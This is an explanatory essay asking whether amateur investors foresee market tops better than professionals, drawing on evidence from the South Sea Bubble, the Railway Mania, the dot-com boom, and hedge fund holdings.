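# Do casual traders predict market tops better than professionals? The evidence from bubbles, surveys and experiments

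## What counts as predicting a market top

A market top is the highest price that an asset, such as a company's shares or a house, reaches before a large and lasting fall. Investors who sell near a top keep gains that those still holding will lose, and people have long argued about whether anyone, amateur or professional, can do this on purpose. Amateurs, or retail investors, trade their own money, usually in small amounts and not as a job. Institutional investors are organisations whose staff invest money for a living, such as mutual funds, pension funds, banks and hedge funds. Institutions have more data and more time, so it would be surprising if amateurs saw tops coming sooner. It is still possible, because people trading their own savings answer to no client and can leave the market on any day they like.

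The idea that casual traders predict market tops can mean two things. Taken literally, it means that amateurs expect the fall, or sell before it, more often than professionals do. Other people use it to mean that amateurs are most enthusiastic just before prices fall, as in the story of the financier who sold his shares after a shoeshine boy gave him tips. Amateur enthusiasm would then be a contrarian indicator, a sign that prices will do the opposite of what amateurs expect, and it would work because amateurs forecast badly. Sceptics hold that neither group can time the top reliably.

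These claims are easy to confuse. If retail buying hits a record in the month of a peak, that is evidence against the theory that amateurs foresee peaks. But it is a usable warning only if retail buying was not also hitting records a year earlier, when prices still had a long way to rise.

### Why nobody can see a top at the time

American share prices peaked in March 2000. Alan Greenspan (2002) noted in *Economic volatility*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US central bank, that the market then moved roughly sideways until September. During those six months, someone watching prices could not tell whether the market had peaked or only paused. Greenspan said bubbles in general were similarly hard to identify. He and his colleagues suspected one in the 1990s but found it very hard to be sure "until after the fact".

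It is not yet clear whether the market reached a top in autumn 2026. In September some Wall Street analysts thought that the boom in artificial intelligence shares was ending (CBS News, *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*). Three weeks later technology shares were at record highs (Rao, *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs*, 2026). By 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had fallen more than 10% from its record, a drop usually called a correction (Lichtenberg, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, 2026). The fall in the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 briefly passed 20%, the usual threshold for a bear market (Inquisitr, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026). The S&P 500 had recovered to 7,404 by 1 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026) and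 closed at 7,292 on 4 December (24/7 Wall St., *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally*, 2026). If prices go on to new records, the autumn high was not a top and the September analysts were wrong, but if prices fall much further, it was a top and they were early.

"Bubble" is a harder word to pin down than "top". Baumann and Janischewski (2025), in *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, sorted 122 papers by the definition each one used. Most compare the price with a fundamental value, commonly the present value of all the cash the asset will pay its owner in future, so that

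bubble = market price − fundamental value.

Some papers look only at the price and call any boom followed by a bust a bubble. This definition can give different results from one based on overpricing, because an asset may stay overpriced for years without crashing. For judging forecasts, it makes sense to require both a price rise well beyond what the asset's future income can justify and a collapse afterward.

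Nobody can observe future income. Greenspan's speech gives the example of the S&P 500, whose price rose from 15 times its companies' yearly earnings to nearly 30 times between 1995 and 2000. If companies pay out 60% of earnings, a buyer at 15 times earnings receives 4% of the price each year (0.6 ÷ 15), and a buyer at 30 times receives 2%. In the simplest valuation formula, that yield equals the return investors require minus the growth rate they expect. So if investors still wanted the same return, the doubling was justified only if real earnings would grow two percentage points a year faster forever. Greenspan concluded afterwards that prices had risen beyond anything the economy could support, but nobody could have settled that from a price chart in 1999.

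Robert Shiller and Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, disagree about whether a price rise must have a predictable end to count as a bubble. In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller defines a bubble as a process in which news of rising prices stirs up enthusiasm, which spreads from person to person along with stories that might justify the rise. This definition allows for a bubble that no one can time. Fama defines a bubble as an irrational strong price increase "that implies a predictable strong decline", as quoted in *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019), so a rise doesn't count if nobody could have predicted the fall.

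### Four ways to test a group's foresight

The most direct test is to ask people what they expect. Surveys and published predictions leave a dated record of opinions that can't be changed after the event. But giving an opinion risks no money, and someone who tells a pollster that shares are overpriced may keep holding them. Published warnings also have a selection problem, because people tend to forget the identical warnings that came before a further rise. Fight Finance's *Asset Bubbles*, a set of teaching slides, quotes Fama's complaint that after any fall "you always find people who said before the fact" that prices were too high.

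Net buying, meaning a group's purchases minus its sales over some period, is a closer measure of what people believed strongly enough to act on, but a sale is not always a forecast. A family may sell shares to pay for a house. A fund may sell because its customers want their money back, or because a risk limit forces it to. For example, a pension fund might have 60 million in shares and 40 million in bonds, and rules that keep 60% of its money in shares. If the shares double, it has 120 million in shares out of 160 million, or 75%, and has to sell 24 million of shares to get back to 60%. In a trading record this looks like a well-timed sale near the top, but the fund's managers may have had no view about the market.

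Researchers who lack trading records compare holdings before and after the peak. They have to count shares rather than their value, since the value rises with the price even if the owner does nothing. Snapshots also miss whatever an investor bought and sold between them, and individuals' holdings are hard to observe. Sammon and Shim (2024), in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, used quarterly filings and transaction data to track every share that changed hands in a large set of US stocks from 2002 to 2021. Their sources did not cover retail investors, who appear only in a leftover category with small institutions. Any mistake in counting the other groups ends up in that category, so inferring amateurs' trades from institutions' trades calls for caution.

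Profit seems to be a useful test of prediction only if it accounts for how much money people had in the market and when, because a share's own return can hide bad timing. Suppose an amateur buys 1,000 dollars of shares at 100 dollars each and another 10,000 dollars' worth at 200, and the price then falls to 150. The share has gained 50% since the first purchase, but the amateur has paid 11,000 dollars for 60 shares now worth 9,000, a loss of 18%. Even when profit is weighted by money invested, it does not separate foresight from luck. People who bought early and forgot about their shares can come out well ahead without having predicted anything, and a few large winners can make a whole group look skilled. The result also depends on the end date the researcher chooses.

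### Every share sold has a buyer

Every share sold is also bought, which limits what any trading data can show. Suppose professionals own 600 of a company's 1,000 shares and amateurs own the other 400. If professionals sell 100 more shares than they buy near the top, and nobody else trades, amateurs must buy 100 more than they sell, leaving each group with 500. "Professionals sold at the top" and "amateurs bought at the top" then describe the same trades, so they are one piece of evidence, not two.

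The rule also means that not everyone can avoid the fall. Each of the 1,000 shares has an owner on the day of the peak, and those owners together bear the whole fall. A group can avoid it only to the extent that others buy the group's shares.

There are usually other parties, though, so one group's purchases needn't match the other's sales. Companies issue new shares, and insiders such as founders and executives sell their own. Suppose a company issues 50 shares and its founders sell 30 in the same month. Outside investors must buy those 80 shares, and professionals might buy 30 and amateurs 50. Both groups would then have bought at the top, while only the company and its founders sold. Short sellers also add to the supply by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less.

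These third parties play a large role in practice. Sammon and Shim found that when index funds (funds that hold every stock in an index) bought an extra 1% of a company's shares, the company supplied 0.64% on average, mostly through shares it paid to employees. Most other big institutions bought alongside the index funds. When index funds sold, companies absorbed much less, and over a full year the buyers were almost entirely in the leftover category of retail investors and small institutions. These findings are averages over two decades, not figures for market tops, but they show how small investors can end up buying what institutions sell without either side having a view on where prices are going.

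### How often a boom ends in a crash

To judge whether someone predicted a crash, we need to know how often crashes follow booms anyway. Greenwood and colleagues found 40 cases from 1928 onwards in which a US industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years. By that definition, 21 of the 40 booms were followed by a crash, compared with a 14% chance of a crash for any industry in any two-year period.

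So a doubling in price is a warning, and a steeper rise is a stronger one. Of the 15 cases in which an industry gained 150%, 80% ended in a crash. Outside the United States, 53 of 107 comparable booms ended in a crash, again about half.

The warning is much weaker as a guide to when to sell. In the 21 American cases that did crash, prices first rose another 30% on average, and the peak came about six months after the doubling. Individual cases varied widely. Coal shares met the test in June 2008, at their peak. Computer hardware shares met it in March 1999 and gained another 113% over the next 17 months. A trader who had sold $100 of them short that March would have needed $213 to buy them back at the top. Two years after the warning, the shares were 32% below their March 1999 level, so the trader could have made money by holding on, but only if lenders had kept lending to them. Economists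 use the term "limits to arbitrage" for such costs and risks, which keep informed traders from betting against a price they know is wrong and may even lead them to ride the bubble.

The 19 industries that did not crash gained another 46% on average in two years. Across all 40, the average return over those two years was zero, about the same as the market's. So Fama is right that a steep rise does not by itself predict unusually poor returns, though it does make a crash far more likely. Greenwood and colleagues could not call the peak, but they could improve on forecasts based on the price rise alone, because booms that crashed tended to have more volatile and more sharply accelerating prices, more new share issues, and larger gains among the industry's younger firms.

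Anyone who responded to each of these doublings by predicting a crash within two years would have been right about half the time, just by reading a price chart. Forecasters need to do better than that to show skill.

### How many right calls make a record

If a newsletter writer announces every month for eight years that the market has reached its top, and the market peaks only once in that time, 95 of the 96 calls are wrong. The writer can still truthfully advertise having called the top. But readers have no way to recognise the correct call at the time, and those who sell at the first one might miss years of gains.

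Shiller drew attention to high US share prices in December 1996, and prices then doubled before they fell. When a *New Yorker* interviewer mentioned in 2010 that some people had warned of an unsustainable bubble, Fama replied that Shiller had been saying so "since 1996" (quoted in WESA, 2013). The interviewer answered that Shiller had also called housing a bubble in 2004 and 2005. It seems fair to credit Shiller with noticing that prices were high, which is a judgement about value, but not with timing the top in shares, which would have required a date.

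A forecast that others can score needs a date, or at least a range of dates. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) looked for bubbles likely to end within about six months and put three forecasts on record in November 2009, before the outcomes were known. A forecast reproduced in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) is more specific. Issued on 10 July 2009, it gave 17 to 27 July as the most likely time for a crash in the Shanghai share index, and it stated a probability for that range. The forecasters also cautioned that their method predicts the end of a bubble, which may not be a crash. Few of the amateurs or professionals whose market calls become famous have made forecasts so easy to check.

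Even with perfect records, the small number of market tops would make it hard to rule out luck. Suppose researchers can judge a group's predictions in eight episodes, and the group was on the right side of the top in six. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 14% of the time, since 37 of the 256 equally likely outcomes have six or more correct guesses. If eight people each tossed a coin eight times, the chance that at least one of them would do that well is about 71%. Getting at least seven right would be stronger evidence of skill, since it happens by luck only 3.5% of the time.

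The episodes also aren't all independent. Of the 40 American booms, four began in 1928 and 1929 and belong to the same stock market bubble, and another four belong to the technology boom of the late 1990s. An investor who sold everything in early 2000 made one good decision, even if it covered several industries.

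## Investors in Britain's bubbles of 1720 and 1845

The South Sea Company started in 1711 to deal with the British government's unpaid bills. Contractors who had supplied the armed forces swapped those bills for shares in the company, which collected interest from the government and passed it on to them. The government also gave the company a monopoly on British trade with much of the Americas. According to Odlyzko (2020), in *Isaac Newton and the perils of the financial South Sea*, that trade, which included shipping enslaved Africans to the Spanish colonies, probably lost money.

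In January 1720 the South Sea Company offered to take over almost the whole national debt, and in February Parliament chose its plan over a rival one from the Bank of England. The terms gave the company a reason to push its share price as high as possible, as The Conversation's *Women were to blame for the South Sea Bubble* explains. Roughly speaking, the company could create ten new shares for every £1,000 of debt it took over. If shares cost £100, a creditor owed £1,000 would take all ten. If they cost £500, the creditor would take two, and the company could sell the other eight.

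The company sold new shares to the public four times between April and August. Just before the first sale, an anonymous "friend" of the company argued in a newspaper that the more the new shares cost, the better investors would do. Odlyzko explains the trick with an imaginary company that has $100,000 and 500 shares, each worth $200. If it sells 2,000 new shares at $600, it has $1.3 million and 2,500 shares, each worth $520. The original owners gain $320 a share, but only because the newcomers paid $600 for shares worth $520. Three printed replies to the article survive, the first from 16 April. Anyone who read the papers that month could learn why the shares might be overpriced, so professionals had no great advantage in finding the argument.

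A share cost about £130 at the start of the year. The price jumped in late March, stayed fairly level until late May, then climbed to £765 by 23 June. It went above £800 during the summer and collapsed in September. On 16 June, King George I's agents paid £45,450 for 60 shares, according to an account published by Transcribe Georgian Papers, an archive project. According to a second document from the project, the same holding was worth £9,746 in February 1722, including dividends, a loss of 79%. But the shares were only part of a larger transaction, on which the King gained £45,304 overall, according to the same document.

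People who owned shares by mid-1719 and did nothing also came out ahead, without needing foresight. Odlyzko estimates that they were up about 50% a few years later, on top of generous dividends.

### Hoare's Bank

The best-documented professional winner is Hoare's Bank, a small London bank. Temin and Voth (2004), in *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, examined its daily trades and found that it made more than £28,000 on South Sea shares, at a time when £200 a year was a comfortable middle-class income. The profit was about 70% of the £39,608 of their own capital that the partners had in the bank in 1720.

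Temin and Voth argue that the bank knew the shares were overpriced and bought them anyway, to sell later at a higher price. One sign is how little it would lend to customers against the shares. A lender that takes shares as security has to sell them if the borrower doesn't repay, so it will lend less if it expects the price to fall. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a careful lender would also lend little against a share with a volatile price, even if it didn't think the share was overpriced.

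*Banking as an emerging technology* (Temin and Voth, 2006) reports that 14% of the bank's assets were in South Sea shares in its accounts for 24 June 1720. The bank valued these at about £250 each, roughly what it had paid, although the market price the day before was £765. It had probably bought most of them before the steep climb began in late May, and it was still holding them after the price had tripled. It then sold while prices were high, and in November 1721 the partners took out more than £27,000 of their trading profits.

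This trading was skilful, or at least very profitable, but it did not require the partners to know when the top would come. Temin and Voth think that informed investors held on because none of them could burst the bubble alone, and that they would trade against it only when some event led them to act together. Economists have also developed formal models of this idea.

Hoare's ledgers exist because the bank is still in business, so its results may not be typical of professionals in general. Most of the bankers working in London's West End in 1700 had left the trade by 1725, and many banks disappeared around the time of the bubble. Temin and Voth call Hoare's atypical for this reason, and say that they would have liked to compare it with banks that failed but could not. If two dozen banks had all gambled on South Sea shares by tossing a coin, and the losers had closed and thrown away their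 books, a historian would find only the winners' ledgers. Temin and Voth also used records from a competitor, Child's Bank, for their book *Prometheus Shackled*, but Child's survived too.

At least one professional gave in late. Odlyzko quotes a prominent London banker who had long doubted the scheme but wrote in June 1720 that when the rest of the world was mad "we must imitate them in some measure".

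It is also doubtful whether Hoare's was an institutional investor in the modern sense. Two brothers, Henry and Benjamin Hoare, ran it in 1720 and were personally liable for all its debts. They traded for themselves, as amateurs do today, whereas a modern fund manager may lose clients if the fund lags behind a rising market. Their success is therefore weak evidence about how mutual funds or pension funds behave near a top.

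### Isaac Newton and Thomas Guy

Isaac Newton traded his own money, which makes him a retail investor, although as Master of the Royal Mint he knew far more about finance than most people. He had a little over £30,000 before the bubble, nearly half of it in South Sea shares, mostly bought at £100 or less. He gave orders to sell 30 shares on 19 April 1720 and 70 more on 23 April. Odlyzko thinks these 100 shares were all or nearly all of his holding, and puts his profit at about £20,000.

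Newton appears to have started buying again in mid-June, at about twice the price he had sold for, according to an earlier article by Odlyzko in Financial History (2018). He kept buying until late August, by which time almost everything he owned was in South Sea shares. By mid-1721 he was worth about £20,000. If he had stayed out after April, he would have had more than £50,000. He left about £30,000 when he died in 1727, so the bubble did not ruin him, contrary to some accounts.

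Odlyzko pieced this story together from incomplete records, and no surviving document gives Newton's reasons. A long shareholders' meeting on 21 April, between his two sales, may have strengthened his doubts. His return is a little easier to explain. Newton was one of four executors of a friend's estate, and in the spring they put some of its money into South Sea shares at the main heir's request. Newton then watched the price rise for several weeks before buying shares again for himself.

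Thomas Guy, a London bookseller, began selling the day after the same meeting and made an enormous profit. Unlike Newton, he did not buy his shares back, and he used the money to found Guy's Hospital.

In April both men correctly judged that the shares were too expensive. As a prediction of the top, their judgement was at least two months early, and the price about doubled in that time. Guy ended up with a fortune because he had the patience to accept having sold too soon, which didn't require him to predict the top.

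Famous investors like Newton and Guy are a poor sample of amateurs. People still tell Newton's story because he was a genius who lost money, and Guy's because he founded a hospital. Odlyzko believes that only a small minority of investors were sceptical enough to sell early.

### Women, dealers and borrowers

Company registers are better evidence, because clerks recorded every transfer of shares, regardless of who traded or whether they made money. Carlos and Neal (2006), in *The micro‐foundations of the early London capital market*, found roughly 7,000 transfers of Bank of England shares in 1720. More than 8,000 people from across society held the shares at some point between 1720 and 1725.

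Women seem to have handled the 1720 bubble rather well, though some men blamed them for it. Carlos and Neal (2004), in *Women investors in early capital markets, 1720–1725*, studied every woman who traded Bank of England shares at the height of the boom and found that as a group they made money on their trades. Property Chronicle's summary of the study reports that women accounted for 10% of all sales in 1720 and 8% of all purchases. Since total sales equal total purchases, women as a group must have sold more than they bought, provided that both percentages use the same measure. Their share of the Bank's stock then grew from the end of 1720 to 1725. Selling during a boom and buying after it is consistent with good timing, although some sellers may simply have needed the money.

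Royal African Company shares were more speculative, so they are a harder test. In *Financial acumen, women speculators, and the Royal African company*, Carlos, Maguire and Neal (2006) found that women who traded these shares in 1720 at worst broke even. Whether they made a profit depends on the set of prices used to value their trades.

These results show that many outsiders came through 1720 without losing money. But a few big winners could account for a group's profit, so the results don't show that women did better than men or that the typical woman gained. One of the women, a widow named Johanna, took over her husband's holdings and built a large business dealing in Bank of England shares. She was not a casual investor, so it would be a mistake to count her as an outsider because she was a woman.

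How much people traded might be a better way to separate amateurs from professionals. In *Networks and Market Makers in Bank of England Shares*, Carlos, Neal and Wandschneider (2007) counted 2,549 buyers and 2,509 sellers in 1720, but 15 people took part in a third of all transactions. These dealers were the nearest thing the market had to full-time professionals. Comparing their profits with everyone else's would help show whether amateurs or professionals timed the bubble better.

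Borrowing also seems to have mattered a great deal. In *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, Braggion, Frehen and Jerphanion (2020) traced every trade in three companies during 1720 and matched the traders to their loans from the Bank of England. These companies made up about half of the market by value before the bubble, so this evidence is much broader than a single bank's ledger. Investors with loans made large trading losses and tended to copy the borrowing and trading of people they were connected to.

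One possible reason is that loans let people buy more at high prices and forced them to sell after a fall, when lenders wanted their money back. But people who chose to borrow may already have been more excitable or less experienced, in which case they might have lost money even without the loans.

### The Railway Mania

British railway shares doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then collapsed over the rest of the decade (Turner 2011, *Railway Mania*). In the traditional story, naive investors rushed to buy near the top and lost their money to railway insiders. This is an early version of the idea that amateur enthusiasm marks a peak.

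Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012), tested the story of the naive investor against extensive records of who invested in 1845 and 1846. They found very few investors whom they could class as naive. Insiders had invested substantial amounts of their own capital, and they did no better than other experienced investors. Turner, in *Who Invests during Bubbles?* (2012), called the study one of the first serious attempts to find out who buys during a bubble.

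If few novices held railway shares, experienced people must have borne most of the losses. That counts against both the view that experience protects investors from bubbles and the theory that a rush of novices signals the top. But it offers little support for the claim that amateurs see tops coming, since novices may have stayed away because they had no money to invest rather than because they expected a crash. A person could also be an experienced investor in 1845 without trading for a living, so the study does not really compare amateurs with professionals.

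Investor lists from the boom avoid the survival problem of Hoare's ledgers because they include people who went on to lose heavily. But they leave out anyone who saw trouble coming and never invested, so they may be missing the people with the best foresight.

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, offers an explanation of how experienced investors got caught. He found that share prices reflected short-term changes in dividends, but that investors could not foresee changes further ahead. Suppose a share pays £5 a year and investors want a 5% return. If they expect the £5 to continue forever, they will pay £100. They may be right about next year's dividend, but if it later drops to £3 for good, the share will be worth only £60. On this view, railway investors were reasonable but forecast the long term badly, and they had no obvious moment to sell.

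Informed investors had more success half a century later, when bicycle shares boomed and crashed. Quinn and Turner (2021), in *Riding the Bubble or Taken for a Ride?*, followed 12,000 investors in British bicycle companies between 1895 and 1900 and found that the informed ones cut their holdings substantially. This may not reflect skill at timing markets. A director of a bicycle company could learn before the public that orders were falling, and would then have had good reason to sell without any view on when the boom would end.

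## Technology shares, 1998 to 2000

Shares in US internet companies rose more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost the whole gain by the end of 2000, according to Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania*. Newspapers at the time often credited individual investors with the boom. Researchers can check that story much more closely than the stories about 1720. US institutions managing more than $100 million must report their shareholdings to the regulator every quarter, and Nasdaq, where many technology companies list their shares, kept records of the brokers on both sides of each trade.

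### Who bought on the way up

In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, Griffin, Harris and colleagues used both sources to study Nasdaq companies in software and computer services, about 500 on an average day. They left out Microsoft because it would have made up 45% of the group's value on average. An index of these shares peaked on 9 March 2000 at 5.7 times its value at the start of 1997.

A fund's technology holdings can grow without any decision by its manager, because prices rise or because customers send in money. Griffin and colleagues therefore measured active buying:

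active buying = closing holdings − value the opening holdings would have reached untouched − purchases paid for by customers' new money.

Suppose a mutual fund's holdings of technology shares grow from $100 million to $135 million in a quarter. A 20% rise in prices accounts for $20 million of the increase, new deposits paid for another $5 million of shares, and the manager chose to buy the remaining $10 million. The study counts the $5 million as buying by individuals because the fund's customers decided to send that money.

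| Share of net purchases of technology stocks | January 1997 to March 2000 | April 2000 to March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Total | $159 billion | $75 billion |

Professionals did most of the buying of technology shares during the boom. They seem to have chosen technology deliberately, since institutions accounted for only 31% of net purchases in the rest of the stock market over the same three years.

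Individuals bought heavily in 1997 and again in the first half of 1999, while institutions were the main buyers from June 1999 to March 2000. Anyone who took heavy buying by individuals as a sign of the top would have sold in 1997, or at the latest in mid-1999, and missed the steepest part of the rise.

The figures for individuals need some caution because, as in Sammon and Shim's study, they include every share not known to belong to institutions or company insiders. The errors are largest for newly listed companies, because the databases miss some of their insiders' holdings. By this method, individuals seemed to own 62.5% of the shares sold in technology listings, whereas an earlier study using actual allocation records found that they received 27.2% of new issues. Griffin and colleagues therefore excluded each company for the quarter in which it listed. When they included the new listings,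 institutions still made 55.7% of the purchases, so the main result does not depend on this exclusion.

Ofek and Richardson reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In March 2000, institutions owned 25.9% of the typical internet company, compared with 40.2% of the typical non-internet company. The largest pension funds had only 2.3% of their share portfolios in internet companies, which made up 4.38% of the market. This suggests that many professionals, or at least pension funds, were wary of the sector.

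I think both results can be right because they measure different things. Ofek and Richardson counted every company equally, so their median reflects the many small internet firms. Griffin and colleagues also found that individuals dominated the buying of small technology companies. Most of the money was in the large companies, where institutions bought more. Institutions can also own relatively little of a sector while adding to their holdings faster than other investors.

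Companies and their insiders, who knew the businesses best, sold many of these shares to both amateurs and professionals. The supply of technology shares grew by $224.5 billion up to March 2000, and insiders' sales made up 17% of that, or about $38 billion.

### March 2000, day by day

The quarterly reports are too coarse to show who sold first, so Griffin and colleagues used Nasdaq's trading records. They sorted 619 brokers, which handled 98% of the exchange's volume, by the kind of client each served. Trades through Charles Schwab, for example, count as trades by customers of discount brokers, who pay low commissions and place their own orders, mostly without advice.

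Institutions' net buying for the year reached its highest point on 7 March, two days before the index peaked. From 8 March to the end of April, they sold shares worth 0.87% of the sector's total value. Most groups of individual clients bought throughout that period, and customers of discount brokers bought the most. The index had lost only 8.5% by 27 March but fell another 31.6% by 28 April, so institutions that sold in mid-March avoided most of the spring's losses.

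Almost no money left technology funds or similar growth funds in those weeks, so the managers who sold did so by choice, not to meet customer withdrawals.

This is the strongest evidence from the period that professionals timed the top better than amateurs, but it is weaker than it first appears. Institutions owned about 49% of the large technology companies at the end of March, so if they sold 0.87% of the sector, they sold less than 2% of their holdings. The true figure may be higher, because 38% of the volume went through brokers that served both institutions and individuals, whose trades could not be separated in the study. Even so, institutions kept most of their technology shares as prices fell.

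Institutions also went back to buying. Over the year after the peak, they made 36.4% of net purchases, or about $27 billion, while the sector lost 73% of its value. Independent investment advisers, firms that manage portfolios for clients, bought heavily in the first six months of the fall. Individuals did worse, buying about $37 billion directly, but professionals shared the losses.

Griffin, Harris and Topaloglu (2003) found in *Investor Behavior over the Rise and Fall of Nasdaq* that institutions tended to buy the day after the market rose and sell after it dipped, both before and after the peak. Selling once a fall has begun doesn't require forecasting it, because an investor who always sells after a dip will sell soon after every top without knowing it was the top. The same investor will also sell after every temporary dip, and may have to buy back at a higher price.

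### The peaks of 580 companies

Technology companies peaked at different times, which gives researchers many more tops to study. Griffin and colleagues found 580 individual peaks between 1997 and 2000, 151 of them in March 2000. The main group of institutions bought about 0.35% of a company's shares on average in the month before its peak and sold about 0.37% in the month after. Customers of discount brokers increased their buying on the day before the peak and the day of the peak, and they kept buying as the price fell.

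Individuals look a little better over longer periods. In the quarterly figures, those who invested directly were net sellers in the six months before the average peak, but they became net buyers afterwards. A simpler explanation than foresight is that they tended to sell shares that had recently gone up and buy shares that had recently gone down. That habit would produce sales before a peak and purchases after it, whether or not anyone expected a fall.

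Institutions' own trading may also have caused some of the peaks they seem to have predicted. If heavy buying by institutions pushes up a share's price, the price will tend to stop rising when they stop buying. A researcher looking back from the peak will then find that institutions bought until just before it and sold just after, even if none of them predicted anything. Institutions were large enough investors in the bigger companies for this to be a real possibility.

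Among the largest quarter of US companies, the shares that institutions had bought most heavily relative to individuals in the year before March 2000 fell much further over the next two years than the shares that individuals had favoured. Most of the difference disappears after adjusting for how expensive the shares were, but that doesn't excuse the institutions, because their mistake was buying expensive shares.

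In a few cases, institutions should have known that a price was wrong. Six companies had sold part of a subsidiary to the public, and the stock market valued the part they kept at more than the entire parent company. Suppose a parent owns $10 billion of its subsidiary's shares, but all its own shares together cost $8 billion. Unless the rest of its business is worth less than nothing, the subsidiary is too expensive compared with the parent. Griffin and colleagues found that institutions bought shares in these subsidiaries until 12 days before the discrepancy closed, then sold. Customers of discount brokers kept buying until it closed. Six companies are too few to prove much, but the pattern is consistent with institutions knowingly holding overpriced shares and planning to sell them to someone else.

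### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions, and are freer than most funds to bet on falling prices. This made them the professionals most likely to recognise the bubble and trade against it. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined the quarterly holdings of 53 hedge fund firms from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as those of the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales. They used sales because many of these companies had no profits.

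The hedge funds mostly invested in the bubble rather than betting against it. When Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, they had 31% of their share portfolios in these companies, which made up 21% of the market. The quarterly reports do not include short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also studied the funds' monthly returns. These rose and fell with technology shares, which suggests that the funds had not offset their holdings by betting on a fall.

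Before reaching that position, the funds made a serious mistake. They built up technology holdings in late 1998 and cut them in early 1999, a year too soon. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran investments at George Soros's firm, said they had been "too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble". Between July and September 1999 the funds raised the technology part of their portfolios from 16% to 29%. Technology shares then almost doubled by February. The funds' technology holdings were largest relative to the market's in September, at 29% against 17%, and the gap narrowed slightly before the peak.

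As a group, hedge funds did not predict the top. They sold technology shares too early once, bought back in, and still had large holdings when prices began to fall.

Hedge funds did better with individual companies. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40%, about three-quarters as much, at the end of the quarter in which it peaked. They continued to sell afterwards, and they reduced their stake before most of the fall. A portfolio copying their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter. The funds had no such advantage in shares outside technology.

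This is better evidence of skill than the broker records provide. The 53 firms owned only about 0.3% of the US stock market, so their trades are unlikely to have created the peaks. But the data cover only 12 quarters, and Brunnermeier and Nagel warn that skill is hard to tell from luck over so short a period. Kaizoji and Sornette (2008) add in *Market Bubbles and Crashes* that studies of successful hedge funds may overlook the ones that failed. That is less of a problem here, because Brunnermeier and Nagel picked their firms from lists published before 1998, and the sample includes a famous failure.

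Nagel suggested in Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* (2005) that hedge funds profited by predicting the behaviour of unsophisticated investors, and that there may have been "too many day traders". The hedge fund data cannot confirm this because they do not show who took the other side of the trades. Other institutions bought so much in 1999 and early 2000 that some of the investors hedge funds outguessed were probably professionals too.

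### Why those who saw the bubble did not stop it

Julian Robertson, who ran Tiger Management, thought technology shares were overpriced, and the firm sold nearly all of its holdings in them in 1999. As prices kept rising, its clients began to leave. In October the firm made them wait six months instead of three to withdraw their money, but clients still withdrew about 25% of the assets in one of its main funds in the last quarter of the year. In March 2000, the month in which technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that the fund would close.

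Soros's firm did the opposite, raising its technology holdings from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999. Its main fund attracted new money during the final rise, then suffered losses and withdrawals when prices fell. Druckenmiller resigned in April 2000. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) quotes his explanation of the mistake, which refers to the nine innings of a normal baseball game: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He and Robertson both lost their positions within weeks of the top, even though Robertson had been right about value and Druckenmiller nearly right about timing.

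Tiger's closure illustrates one of the limits to arbitrage. A fund manager who bets against a bubble may lose money for a year or more before being proved right. Clients can't easily tell a manager who is early from one who is wrong, so they withdraw their money, and the manager has to close the position before prices fall. Amateurs had an advantage here because they had no clients to lose, but the trading records suggest that few used it.

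Betting directly on a fall was even harder. Kaizoji and Sornette report that about 70% of mutual funds had rules against short selling. Ofek and Richardson found that short sellers had sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies, and that borrowing internet shares cost about one percentage point a year more than borrowing other shares. They argue that these obstacles kept pessimists out of the market and left optimists to set the price.

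Ofek and Richardson also offer an explanation of the crash that involves no forecasting by outside investors. When a company lists its shares, its founders and early backers usually promise not to sell for some months. Many of these promises expired in 2000, and the insiders, who were less optimistic than the public, could then sell. But Griffin and colleagues found that the expiry dates did not match the peaks in each company's share price well. Only about 31% of them fell within three months of the peak, while about 40% came earlier than that and 29% came later.

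It is also unclear how much the obstacles to short selling mattered. Kaizoji and Sornette describe a study by Battalio and Schultz that found even small investors could have used options, which can pay out when a price falls, to bet cheaply against internet shares, but few did. Battalio and Schultz conclude that the overpricing was less obvious at the time than it is in hindsight. Brunnermeier and Nagel also point out that a ban on short selling or a high fee for it can explain why a manager doesn't bet against an overpriced share, but not why the manager buys it.

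### A model of riding a bubble

Abreu and Brunnermeier's model offers a reason to buy. It makes precise the idea that Temin and Voth used to explain Hoare's Bank, that informed investors may hold an overpriced share because none of them can burst the bubble alone. The model works as follows:

1. A share's price rises quickly, at first because the business really is doing better. At some unknown date the price moves above the share's true value, but over-optimistic investors keep buying and it continues to rise at the same rate.
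2. Informed traders discover the overpricing one after another. Each knows when they found out, but not whether they were among the first or the last.
3. No single trader has enough money to bring the price down. It collapses only when a certain fraction of the informed traders have sold, or when the bubble reaches a maximum size.
4. Each trader wants to sell just before the collapse. Selling too soon means missing gains, and selling too late means losing them.

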